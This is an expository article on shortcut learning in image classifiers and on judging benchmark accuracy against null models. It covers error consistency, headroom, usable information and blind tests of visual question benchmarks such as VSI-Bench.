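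Suppression is more relevant for predicting failures on ordinary photographs, because real aeroplanes rarely have the surface of a clock. Cue conflict is more relevant when a misleading cue may appear in the picture. Shape bias alone can be uninformative in either case, because it excludes every answer that matches neither cue. A network that classified 96 images by shape, four by texture and 1,100 as something else would have the same shape bias as people.

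### Blurring the picture

A network's shape bias can change a great deal without any change to the network. When researchers used Imagen, a model built to generate images, to classify pictures, its shape bias was 99%, and its mistakes resembled human mistakes more than those of any earlier model. The researchers suspected that learning to generate images was the reason. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed that Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, an operation that removes high frequencies and keeps low ones, as blurring does.

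They applied such filters to the test pictures of a large OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP, without retraining it. The test consists of 17 sets of distorted, stylised or sketched pictures. Besides shape bias and accuracy, they measured error consistency, which compares how often two viewers are right or wrong on the same pictures with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

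where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance. If two viewers are each right 80% of the time, they agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 80%, then κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

| Viewer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
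| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring alone gave the model the same shape bias as people and made its errors more similar to human errors than Imagen's were. It also made most of the other models tested more similar to people. Wolff and colleagues suggest that the filter imitates human vision, because the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly for the eye and brain to pass on much fine detail. The blur that worked best was close to the one that best matched measured human sensitivity at that exposure. This explanation may not apply to longer viewing, when people can detect finer detail.

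Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy by six points, so the fine detail had helped it classify these pictures, though it could do most of the task without that detail. A benchmark that rewards accuracy alone gives developers no reason to discard such detail, even where people cannot see it.

### Reading the camera from a network's features

Some fine detail in a picture has nothing to do with the object it shows. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into features for other systems to use. Some were trained on labeled ImageNet pictures, some on pictures with captions, as CLIP was, and some on pictures alone.

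They first altered ImageNet photographs in four ways, often too slightly for a person to notice. They varied the strength of JPEG compression (six settings), sharpening (three), the amount of resizing (three) and the method of resizing (four). They then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's features, without changing the encoder. With encoders trained on captions, this classifier could exceed 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and the amount of resizing, where chance is 17%, 33% and 33%. The method of resizing was the hardest to identify. Accuracy was generally lowest with encoders trained on pictures alone.

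Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with records of the camera and its settings. Some cameras may be popular for particular subjects, so a classifier could identify a camera from the subject alone. To prevent this, they covered the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects, and used different photographers for training and testing. Guessing among the nine camera makers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was more than 20% accurate with every encoder trained on captions, and more than 30% accurate with some. This is far from reliable, but the classifier could use only the thin border left uncovered.

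To find out whether these traces affect recognition, they labelled each test photograph by the training photographs with the most similar encoder features. In one arrangement, only training photographs of the correct category had the same compression as the test photograph, and in the other, only those of the wrong categories did. Accuracy differed markedly between the two arrangements for some encoders, especially those trained on captions. When they assigned the compression settings at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than with uniform compression, so differences in compression should do little harm in an ordinary mixed collection.

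The camera can have a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among photographs of other things. Some encoders were almost perfect when the photographs of other things came from a different type of camera than the given photograph. When they came from the same type, accuracy could fall below 85%, because one of them was sometimes more similar to the given photograph than the correct match was.

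### Where the traces come from

The same group investigated the cause in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). They hypothesized that compression and camera settings are correlated with picture content in the training data. For instance, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network can then reduce its training error by using the traces these settings leave.

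They measured the link between compression and category in ImageNet with Cramér's V:

*V* = √(*χ*² / (*n*(*m* − 1))).

Here *χ*² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if compression and category were unrelated, *n* is the number of photographs, and *m* is the smaller of the number of compression settings and the number of categories. *V* ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.047 for the usual set of 1,000 categories and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories.

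Both associations are weak. Unless the researchers corrected for chance, the associations are even weaker than they look, because unrelated labels would give about 0.03 and 0.04 in sets with so many categories. Still, networks trained on ImageNet-21k contained more information about compression and cameras than networks trained on the smaller set, and this information interfered more with object recognition. The two sets also differ in size and variety, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

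The researchers therefore created a stronger link between compression and category. They defined 22 compression settings and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Each photograph then got its category's setting with probability *q* and a random setting otherwise. About 45 categories shared each setting, so compression alone could not identify a category, but at *q* = 100% it ruled out more than 95% of the wrong answers.

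The features of a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with no such link revealed almost nothing about compression. As *q* increased, the features revealed more, and compression interfered more with recognition. Only strong links noticeably reduced accuracy on the original test photographs. On test photographs with the same planted link, accuracy rose. A researcher who tested only on an ordinary random split would therefore have seen the score improve while the network became worse at recognising objects.

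The link with compression also made the network more sensitive to resizing, camera maker and aperture. The network had apparently learned to use fine traces in general. A similar experiment with planted differences in resizing produced the same pattern.

To test camera settings, the researchers used about 40 million captioned photographs from LAION, grouped by caption topic. They drew three sets of 6.4 million photographs, with a weaker, natural or stronger link between topic and camera settings (*V* of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396). Networks trained with the stronger link were more easily misled by the type of camera and were worse at recognising objects. Selecting photographs this way may also have changed their variety, so the experiment with planted compression is cleaner evidence. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the networks learned these traces as shortcuts.

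### How far training can remove the traces

*Invisible Shortcuts* tests two remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. One is to randomly change colours, blur pictures and turn some grey during training. The other is to add a linear layer to the finished network and train that layer against a classifier that predicts the compression setting. The layer learns to make the classifier's guesses uninformative while keeping the features close to the originals.

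The table's two right-hand columns give the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between a setup in which the trace helps and one in which it misleads. For compression, the task is to name the object, and for the camera, it is to find the matching photograph.

| Remedy | Compression identified (chance 17%) | Camera maker identified (chance 11%) | Object accuracy | Effect of compression | Effect of camera type |
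|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered training pictures | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Without a remedy, the traces affect this network by less than four points, even though the researchers arranged the photographs to make them matter. An ordinary ImageNet network thus relies on the traces a little. The remedies reduce this reliance further but lower accuracy by up to 1.7 points. Part of that loss may come from losing the shortcut's benefit, since the usual test photographs share ImageNet's weak link between compression and category.

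Altering the training pictures also raised accuracy on unusual pictures, from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings, cartoons and toys and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. This is weak evidence about camera traces, because training on grey pictures should help with black-and-white sketches even if camera traces play no role. The added layer is a better test because its training targets only compression. It improved results on unusual or corrupted pictures for many released encoders, mostly those that had been the most sensitive. It sometimes made results worse for less sensitive encoders.

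### Why training favours easy cues

The way training works partly explains why a network that can recognise objects would use compression. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, summarise a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues, and a simplified version shows the main idea.

Suppose that the label *y* is +1 or −1 and that the network computes *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ from two cues. With a standard training rule, each step changes the weight of cue *i* by

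*η* × average of [*y* *x*ᵢ / (1 + exp(*y* *f*))],

where *η* is the step size. At the start both weights are zero, so the denominator is 2 for every picture. If the first cue is simple and always equals the label, then *y* *x*₁ = 1 for every picture, and all the pictures push *w*₁ in the same direction. Suppose that the second cue is just as informative but more complicated, with middling values for one category and either high or low values for the other. Then *y* *x*₂ is positive for some pictures and negative for others, and their effects largely cancel.

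A real network could combine several neurons to use the complicated cue, but training pushes it less and less towards doing so. Once *w*₁ has reached 5, the pictures are already on the right side of the boundary. The fraction 1/(1 + exp(*y* *f*)) has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, so each picture changes the weights about 75 times less than at the start.

This preference can lower an ordinary test score. Şirin and colleagues found that networks classifying pictures of tissue, fabric and ground surfaces relied mostly on the lowest frequencies, which the researchers attribute to shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from the training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%, so the problem seems less serious for object recognition.

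How well an easy cue predicts the label also affects how much a classifier relies on it. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 picture and varied how often it matched the category. They trained simple classifiers on features from six pretrained networks and on raw pixels, then tested them on pictures whose texture pointed to the wrong category. When the texture had matched in 10% of the training pictures, which is chance, the classifiers named the object correctly 57% of the time. Accuracy was 45% with 75% matches but only 11% with 100% matches, when the classifiers chose the texture's category 86% of the time. The sharp drop between 75% and 100% suggests that even a modest number of exceptions in the training data leads a classifier to use the object. This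 may be one reason why the weak links in ImageNet do limited harm, though an artificial texture on 32 × 32 pictures represents natural regularities poorly.

It is less clear whether some architectures are more prone to shortcuts than others. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels whose position indicated the category. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy when the square was missing, and convolutional networks lost the least. But they used only four sets of very small pictures, including handwritten digits and clothing. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found a different ranking when they fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. They blended a digit that indicated the category into the corner of almost every CIFAR-10 training picture. On clean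 pictures, the error rate rose from 3% to 18% for a small transformer, from 4% to 25% for the convolutional network ResNet-18 and from 7% to 52% for VGG-11, an older convolutional network.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also traced where in the network the damage occurs by training some layers on pictures with the planted cue and others on clean pictures. In networks fine-tuned with frequent planted cues, the final layer, which turns features into an answer, accounted for between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the loss of useful information about the object. When that layer alone was trained on clean pictures, most of the extra errors disappeared. The earlier layers had therefore kept much of the information needed to recognise the object, even in networks that had learned to answer from the cue.

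## How to read an accuracy figure when a simple system scores nearly as high

A network that relies on a shortcut can get the same test score as one that recognises the object. Readers of a paper usually cannot retrain the network to find out which it does, but they can often look up how well a null model scored on the same pictures. Comparing the two scores takes more than subtracting one from the other.

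### Why chance is a poor starting point

On Caltech-101, where guessing gets less than 1%, Pinto and colleagues report that researchers took scores above about 40% as substantial progress. The usual way to allow for guessing is to rescale a score *C* so that chance level *c* counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

(*C* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the V1-like model's 67% on Caltech-101, which has 102 categories, becomes (0.67 − 0.0098) / (1 − 0.0098) = 0.67. Its 50% on rendered cars and planes in widely varying views becomes 0, because guessing between two categories also gives 50%.

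Chance accuracy depends only on the number of categories and how often each occurs. It does not reflect how much the pictures within a category differ, which made the two-category test so hard. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach* therefore uses the V1-like model's score as a baseline, and calls it a lower bound on the amount of trivial regularity in a test set. It is a lower bound because another simple system might use regularities that edge filters miss, such as colour. However, the score may slightly overstate the trivial regularity, since the V1-like model probably gets some answers right by using an object's real shape in a standard view.

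### Shamir's correction

Shamir proposed a formula for the "actual accuracy" *P* of a face recognition system:

*P* = *C* − (*B* − 1/*N*).

Here *C* is the system's accuracy on the face areas, *B* is the accuracy of a classifier that receives only background, and *N* is the number of people. The term in brackets is the amount by which the background classifier beats guessing. If the background doesn't help identify people, *B* equals 1/*N* and the formula leaves *C* unchanged.

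The formula fails when the background is informative. On JAFFE, which has ten people, the background classifier scored 94%. A perfect face recogniser would get *P* = 1 − (0.94 − 0.1) = 0.16, and a system that guessed at random would get −0.74. With Shamir's other background scores, the perfect recogniser would get 0.04 on Essex, 0.11 on Yale B, 0.24 on ORL and 0.87 on Colour FERET. A system that never makes a mistake should not get such different results, so *P* measures the dataset more than the system.

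The mistake concerns pictures in which the person could be identified from either the face or the background. A system may recognise someone entirely from the eyes and mouth, but the formula still subtracts that success if another classifier could have identified the person from the background. The formula also fails to meet Shamir's stated aim of counting only the pictures that cannot be identified from the background. On JAFFE those pictures make up 6% of the total, but *P* is 10 points higher because the formula adds chance level back.

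### What two accuracy figures can establish

Let *U* be the share of pictures that the system gets right and the background classifier gets wrong. The share that both get right is then *C* − *U*. This overlap cannot be larger than *C* or *B*. It also cannot be smaller than *C* + *B* − 1, because the two sets of correct answers have to fit into 100% of the pictures. It follows that

max(0, *C* − *B*) ≤ *U* ≤ min(*C*, 1 − *B*).

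Suppose a system scores 90% on both JAFFE and Colour FERET. On JAFFE, *U* is between 0% and 6%, so the background could account for nearly all the score. On Colour FERET, where the background classifier scored 13.5%, *U* is between 76.5% and 86.5%, so most of the score must come from something else.

The same bounds apply to any null model. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the system of Wolf, Hassner and Taigman scored 78.47%, and the null model, the combined V1-like kernels, scored 79.35%. The system could therefore have been right on any number of the 1,239 pairs that the null model got wrong, from none to all. FaceNet scored 99.63%, so its *U*, the share of all pairs that it got right and the null model got wrong, is between 20.28% and 20.65%. When a system beats a good null model, the width of this range equals the system's error rate.

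*U* can overstate or understate how many pairs of faces a system recognises. Coin flips would correctly classify about half of the LFW pairs that the null model gets wrong, which gives a *U* of about 10% without any recognition. A good system may properly recognise many of the pairs that the null model gets right, but *U* excludes them.

### The share of the headroom

A measure that treats a perfect system fairly is the share of the headroom that a system fills:

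*h* = (*C* − *B*) / (1 − *B*).

This rescaling works like the correction for chance, but uses the null model's score instead of chance level. A perfect system always scores 1, and a system that only matches the null model scores 0.

Suppose a system uses the null model's method and also has a way of recognising faces that works on a share *F* of the pairs, independently of whether the null model succeeds. It then fails only when both methods fail, so *C* = 1 − (1 − *F*)(1 − *B*), and solving for *F* gives *h*. If the system does not use the null model's method, *F* equals *C*, and *h* understates its ability.

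The table applies the measure to five systems on LFW, with three different baselines.

| System | Accuracy | Chance (50%) | V1-like model, 2008 (68.08%) | V1-like kernels, 2009 (79.35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, Hassner and Taigman | 78.47% | 57% | 33% | −4% |
| Cox and Pinto | 88.13% | 76% | 63% | 43% |
| Arashloo and Kittler | 95.89% | 92% | 87% | 80% |
| DeepFace | 97.35% | 95% | 92% | 87% |
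| FaceNet | 99.63% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The choice of null model hardly matters for FaceNet, but it determines whether the system of Wolf, Hassner and Taigman seems to have made real progress or none. Both null models use V1-like features, and the later one mainly compares those features in more ways. A value of *h* therefore means little unless the reader knows which null model was used and how much effort went into it.

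The baselines in the table may also be too low for a fair comparison with the deep networks. DeepFace was trained on 4 million additional photographs, while the V1-like kernels used only LFW's own training pairs. A simple system trained on the same additional photographs might score higher than 79.35%.

The measure *h* becomes unstable when the null model is nearly perfect. Each of Shamir's splits of JAFFE had about 44 test pictures, so the 6% of headroom amounts to fewer than three pictures. Classifying one more or one fewer picture correctly changes *h* by almost 40 points.

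### Whether a lead of 0.88 points is reliable

The V1-like kernels beat the system of Wolf, Hassner and Taigman by 0.88 points, with standard errors of 0.55 and 0.51 over LFW's ten test subsets. To judge such a lead, one needs the standard error of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this that he wrote for tests of language models but that work equally well for images. If the two scores were independent, the standard error would be

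√(0.55² + 0.51²) = 0.75 points.

The lead is 1.17 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much in about 24% of comparisons. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors, which equally good systems exceed only 5% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) rates a difference of one standard error as very weak evidence.

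This calculation is too pessimistic if the same subsets are hard for both systems. Suppose that one subset contains unusually many blurred faces, and both systems score two points lower on it. The drop increases the standard error of each score, but it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one system's score from the other's within each subset. For such paired scores, the standard error of the difference is

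√(*a*² + *b*² − 2*abr*),

where *a* and *b* are the two standard errors and *r* is the correlation between the systems' scores across subsets. With *r* = 0.5, it falls to 0.53 points, and the lead is 1.66 times as large. The lead passes the conventional threshold when *r* is above about 0.64. With only ten subsets, a stricter threshold of 2.26 is appropriate, which requires an *r* of about 0.73. The means and standard errors do not reveal *r*, so they cannot show whether the lead is reliable. The twenty subset scores would.

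*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares image models' accuracy on the same pictures before and after an alteration. Pairing the results reduced the standard error of the change in accuracy by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured pictures.

Using the subsets also helps because the 6,000 pairs are not fully independent, since the same person can appear in several of them. On a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage, Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error three times too small. The effect seems minor on LFW, where treating all the pairs as independent gives the V1-like kernels a standard error of √(0.7935 × 0.2065 / 6,000), or 0.52 points, close to the reported 0.55.

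A reliable lead would still not show that the better system is better at recognising faces, because all ten subsets share LFW's low-level regularities.

### Equal scores from different methods

Two systems with the same accuracy can get very different sets of pictures right. Suppose a null model, system A and system B each get 700 of 1,000 pictures right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both the system and the null model right | 650 | 490 |
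| Only the system right | 50 | 210 |
| Only the null model right | 50 | 210 |
| Both wrong | 250 | 90 |

A and B score the same on every measure based on accuracy alone. But of the 300 pictures that the null model gets wrong, A gets 50 right and B gets 210 right.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to detect such differences. This is the measure κ that Wolff and colleagues used to compare image models with people. For systems with accuracies *C* and *B*, the agreement expected by chance is

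*e* = *CB* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *B*).

In the example, *e* = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. System A agrees with the null model on 90% of the pictures (both right or both wrong), so κ = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.76. System B agrees with it on 58%, so κ = 0. The observed agreement *a* also lets us replace the bounds on *U* with an exact value, *U* = (1 − *a* + *C* − *B*) / 2, which is 5% for A and 21% for B.

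Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of pictures on which one copies the other's success or failure, with its results on the rest being independent. System A behaves as if it copied the null model's success or failure on 76% of the pictures.

A high κ does not prove that A uses the null model's shortcuts. Both may fail on the same pictures because those pictures are blurred or mislabeled. Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar methods, and give the comparison of two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different methods.

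On line drawings and cue-conflict images, consistency between people and 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet was close to zero. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. The highest consistency, 0.79, was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. The networks had evidently learned to classify much the same pictures correctly, regardless of their architecture.

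CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had set a record on a benchmark of similarity to the brain, but its errors on cue-conflict images were no more like people's than those of ResNet-50, an ordinary network. Error consistency with people was 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.068 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.331 between pairs of people. The two networks had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other.

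Error consistency works badly when two systems' accuracies are far apart. Even if FaceNet were right about every LFW pair that the V1-like kernels get right, their κ would be only about 0.03, because FaceNet makes too few errors for the two to share. If one system is perfect, κ is zero whatever the other's accuracy. The measure is most useful when the accuracies are similar, which is fortunately also when the bounds on *U* are widest.

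Estimating κ precisely also takes many pictures. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. They recommend using at least 1,000 pictures and aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. When they reanalysed a comparison of 52 models with people, the gap between models and people remained, but every model's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

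Finally, κ ignores which wrong answer a system gives. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) gives the example of two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. The difference matters on Caltech-101, where a system that gives the same wrong answers as the null model would be more suspect than one that only fails on the same images. It does not matter on LFW, where two systems that are both wrong about a pair must have given the same answer.

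### Counting only what a system adds

Pinto, DiCarlo and Cox proposed in 2009 to add new features to the V1-like ones and count only the gain, which can give a very different result from subtracting scores. Suppose a feature that recognises people by distinctive scars settles 5% of the LFW pairs and does no better than chance on the rest, so its accuracy is 52.5%. Subtracting the null model's 79.35% gives −27 points, which makes the feature look useless. But if the scars are as common among the null model's failures as elsewhere, adding the feature would correct 5% of those failures and raise the score by about one point. By contrast, the pixel features tested in 2009 scored well above chance on their own but added nothing to the V1-like features.

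Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make the same argument about language models in *Conditional probing*. They measured how much each layer of a network reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. When they subtracted the result of a baseline that used only the word, the later of two layers in the model ELMo seemed to contain 0.04 bits less than the earlier one. The gap was only 0.02 bits when they gave the classifier the word as well as the layer. Subtraction had made the gap larger by counting information that the later layer had lost but the word already supplied.

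Judging a new system by how much its features add to the V1-like score can also understate a good system. Some of what the V1-like features measure on LFW probably comes from real differences between faces, and measuring those differences again adds nothing to the score. A gain doesn't prove recognition either, because new features that include colour may raise the score by matching the colour of the lighting at an event. The V1-like features can't measure this because they come from grey pictures.

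### Conditional usable information

The general form of this idea comes from information theory. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. By that measure, an encrypted message is as informative as the original, because such an observer could decrypt it.

The measure would also be useless here. The V1-like features come entirely from the pixels, so they cannot contain any information about the label that the pixels lack. Yet a linear classifier scored 67% on Caltech-101 with the features and 17.3% with the pixels, because the filters had put the information into a form it could use.

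Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a family *V* of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Each classifier *f* takes an input *X* and gives every possible label a probability. The remaining uncertainty about the label *Y* is

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the smallest average of −log₂ *f*(*Y* | *X*) that any classifier in *V* can achieve.

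The penalty −log₂ *f* is 0 when a classifier gives the right label a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. The usable information in *X* is the amount by which it reduces the uncertainty:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*),

where *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the uncertainty when the classifier gets no input. Hewitt and colleagues extended this to the information that features *S* add to baseline features *Z*:

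*I*ᵥ(*S* → *Y* | *Z*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*, *S*).

To estimate it, a researcher trains one classifier on the baseline features and another on both sets, then compares their average penalties on new pictures. If *Z* consists of the V1-like features, this is the 2009 proposal with penalties instead of accuracy.

Suppose the task is to tell matched from mismatched faces, with equal numbers of each. Without any input, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A classifier with the simple features is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Adding the system's features raises both figures to 95% and leaves 0.29 bits. The simple features therefore supply 0.28 bits, and the system adds 0.44 bits.

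Penalties can show a contribution that accuracy misses. If new features raise the probability of a right answer from 60% to 90%, the answer was already right, so accuracy doesn't change, but the penalty falls from 0.74 to 0.15 bits. The drawback is that an overconfident classifier receives large penalties for its mistakes. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) found in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that when they trained language models for too long, the estimated usable information fell well before accuracy did.

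Ethayarajh and colleagues also used the measure to find simple cues in datasets. In a popular dataset for detecting hate speech, a list of 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information about the label that the language model BERT could use. They calculate a value for each example as well: the log₂ of the probability a model assigns to the correct label when given the input, minus the log₂ of the probability assigned without the input. Applied to backgrounds, this would show which photographs have a background that reveals the label.

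Later papers have used the conditional form for other purposes. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses it to build tests for datasets, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare the features of different networks.

The result depends on the family of classifiers as well as on the baseline. Suppose that JPEG compression differs between two categories, but a linear classifier cannot detect this from the V1-like features. A deep network may turn the compression trace into a single number that a linear classifier can easily use. The network would then seem to add a great deal of information, all of it from a shortcut. A researcher who suspects this can expand the baseline to include the average colour, a measurement of compression or features from the background. The result then measures only what the network adds to this larger baseline.

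## Testing and repairing a benchmark before it is used

The makers of a benchmark can look for its regularities and remove some of them before anyone reports a score, whereas readers of a published score can only allow for them. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Training a model on the test answers is normally cheating, but here the makers do it to find out how much of the test a model can pass without ever receiving the images.

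### Folds and bias scores

Brown and colleagues designed the procedure for benchmarks that ask questions about images or videos, such as how many chairs a room contains. It has five steps:

1. Split the test questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Train a language model on four of the folds. It receives the questions, the answer options and the right answers, but no images.
3. Let the trained model answer the questions in the fifth fold, again without images.
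4. Repeat this until each fold has been the fifth one once. Every question then has a bias score *s*(*x*) from a model that did not train on it.
5. Remove, rewrite or rebalance the questions with the highest bias scores, and run the procedure again on the rest.

For a multiple-choice question, *s*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it is partial credit based on how close the model's answer is to the right one. The average of *s*(*x*) over all questions is the benchmark's blind (without images) score.

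Brown and colleagues then subtract the score the same model gets before this training. The model may already be able to estimate the usual height of a refrigerator, so the difference measures what it learned from the other test questions. A more powerful model might learn more, so the difference is a lower bound on what can be learned from them. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

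Benchmark makers could also train the blind model on separate data of the same kind, but many of these benchmarks have only a test set. Separate data may also lack quirks that people introduced when they selected the test questions.

When folds are chosen at random, questions about the same room may end up in different folds. A model can then learn something about that room from four folds and use it on the fifth. Brown and colleagues recommend also running the procedure with all questions about each scene kept in the same fold.

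### Blind scores on five benchmarks

The table gives results for Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model. The gains come from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of indoor scenes) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
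| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates. Brown and colleagues still found a gain of 17.0 points when they grouped the VSI-Bench questions by scene, so the gain does not come mainly from shared rooms.

A blind test without training would have missed much of this. The untrained model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on those questions and only 5.4 on MMStar.

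The model learned almost nothing from MMMU's questions, but GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. GPT-4o probably relied on general knowledge, which this procedure is not designed to detect.

Some of the regularities are easy to see. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, reports that 53% of the original benchmark's counting answers are "2" and that always answering "2" scores 62%. The other nine points come from partial credit, since an answer of "2" earns 40% when the right answer is 3. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42.

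Brown and colleagues also used a random forest, a simpler model that combines many decision trees and shows which features matter most. On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that uses only the most frequent answers. The random forest relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) also found that average object and room sizes are enough to answer many of the questions.

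### Whether models with images use the same shortcuts

Systems do not normally train on a benchmark's test answers, but they may train on similar questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms, then fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without them, from 25.9 to 44.7.

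Better use of the video may account for more than 1.6 points of the improvement, since the model may have used the video to answer some questions that it could also have answered from the text. As with backgrounds, a model does not necessarily use every cue available to it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes.

*ReVSI* tests this more directly. For 997 counting questions, the researchers removed every frame that showed the object, so the right answer was always 0. People answered all of them correctly, GPT-5.2 answered 74.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%. Six models fine-tuned for spatial questions scored between 0% and 8.1%, perhaps partly because their training questions never had 0 as an answer. When the whole video was black, InternVL3.5-38B, a general model, answered 0 only 1.2% of the time and consistently answered "2" instead, so it was clearly not using the video.

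### Blind tests of stronger models

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. They also trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, this model beat all the leading models tested with images and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

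The 70% to 80% figure overstates the problem, because it gives credit for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

(*a*₀ − *c*) / (*a*₁ − *c*),

where *a*₀ is accuracy without images, *a*₁ accuracy with them and *c* chance level. For one small model, the uncorrected ratio was 0.83 on a benchmark called BLINK and 0.85 on part of another called MathVerse. After correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the images mattered much more on BLINK.

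Repeating the test also helps to distinguish lucky guesses from answers based on real cues. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of visual reasoning, tested GPT-6 Astra three times on the benchmark's 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times. The paper concluded that the model was mostly guessing on questions with two possible answers.

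When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it usually scored lower than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark makers who test only with an explicit instruction to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

### Removing questions

Brown and colleagues used their findings to make VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote separate filters for each type of question, based on statistics of the answers, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video.

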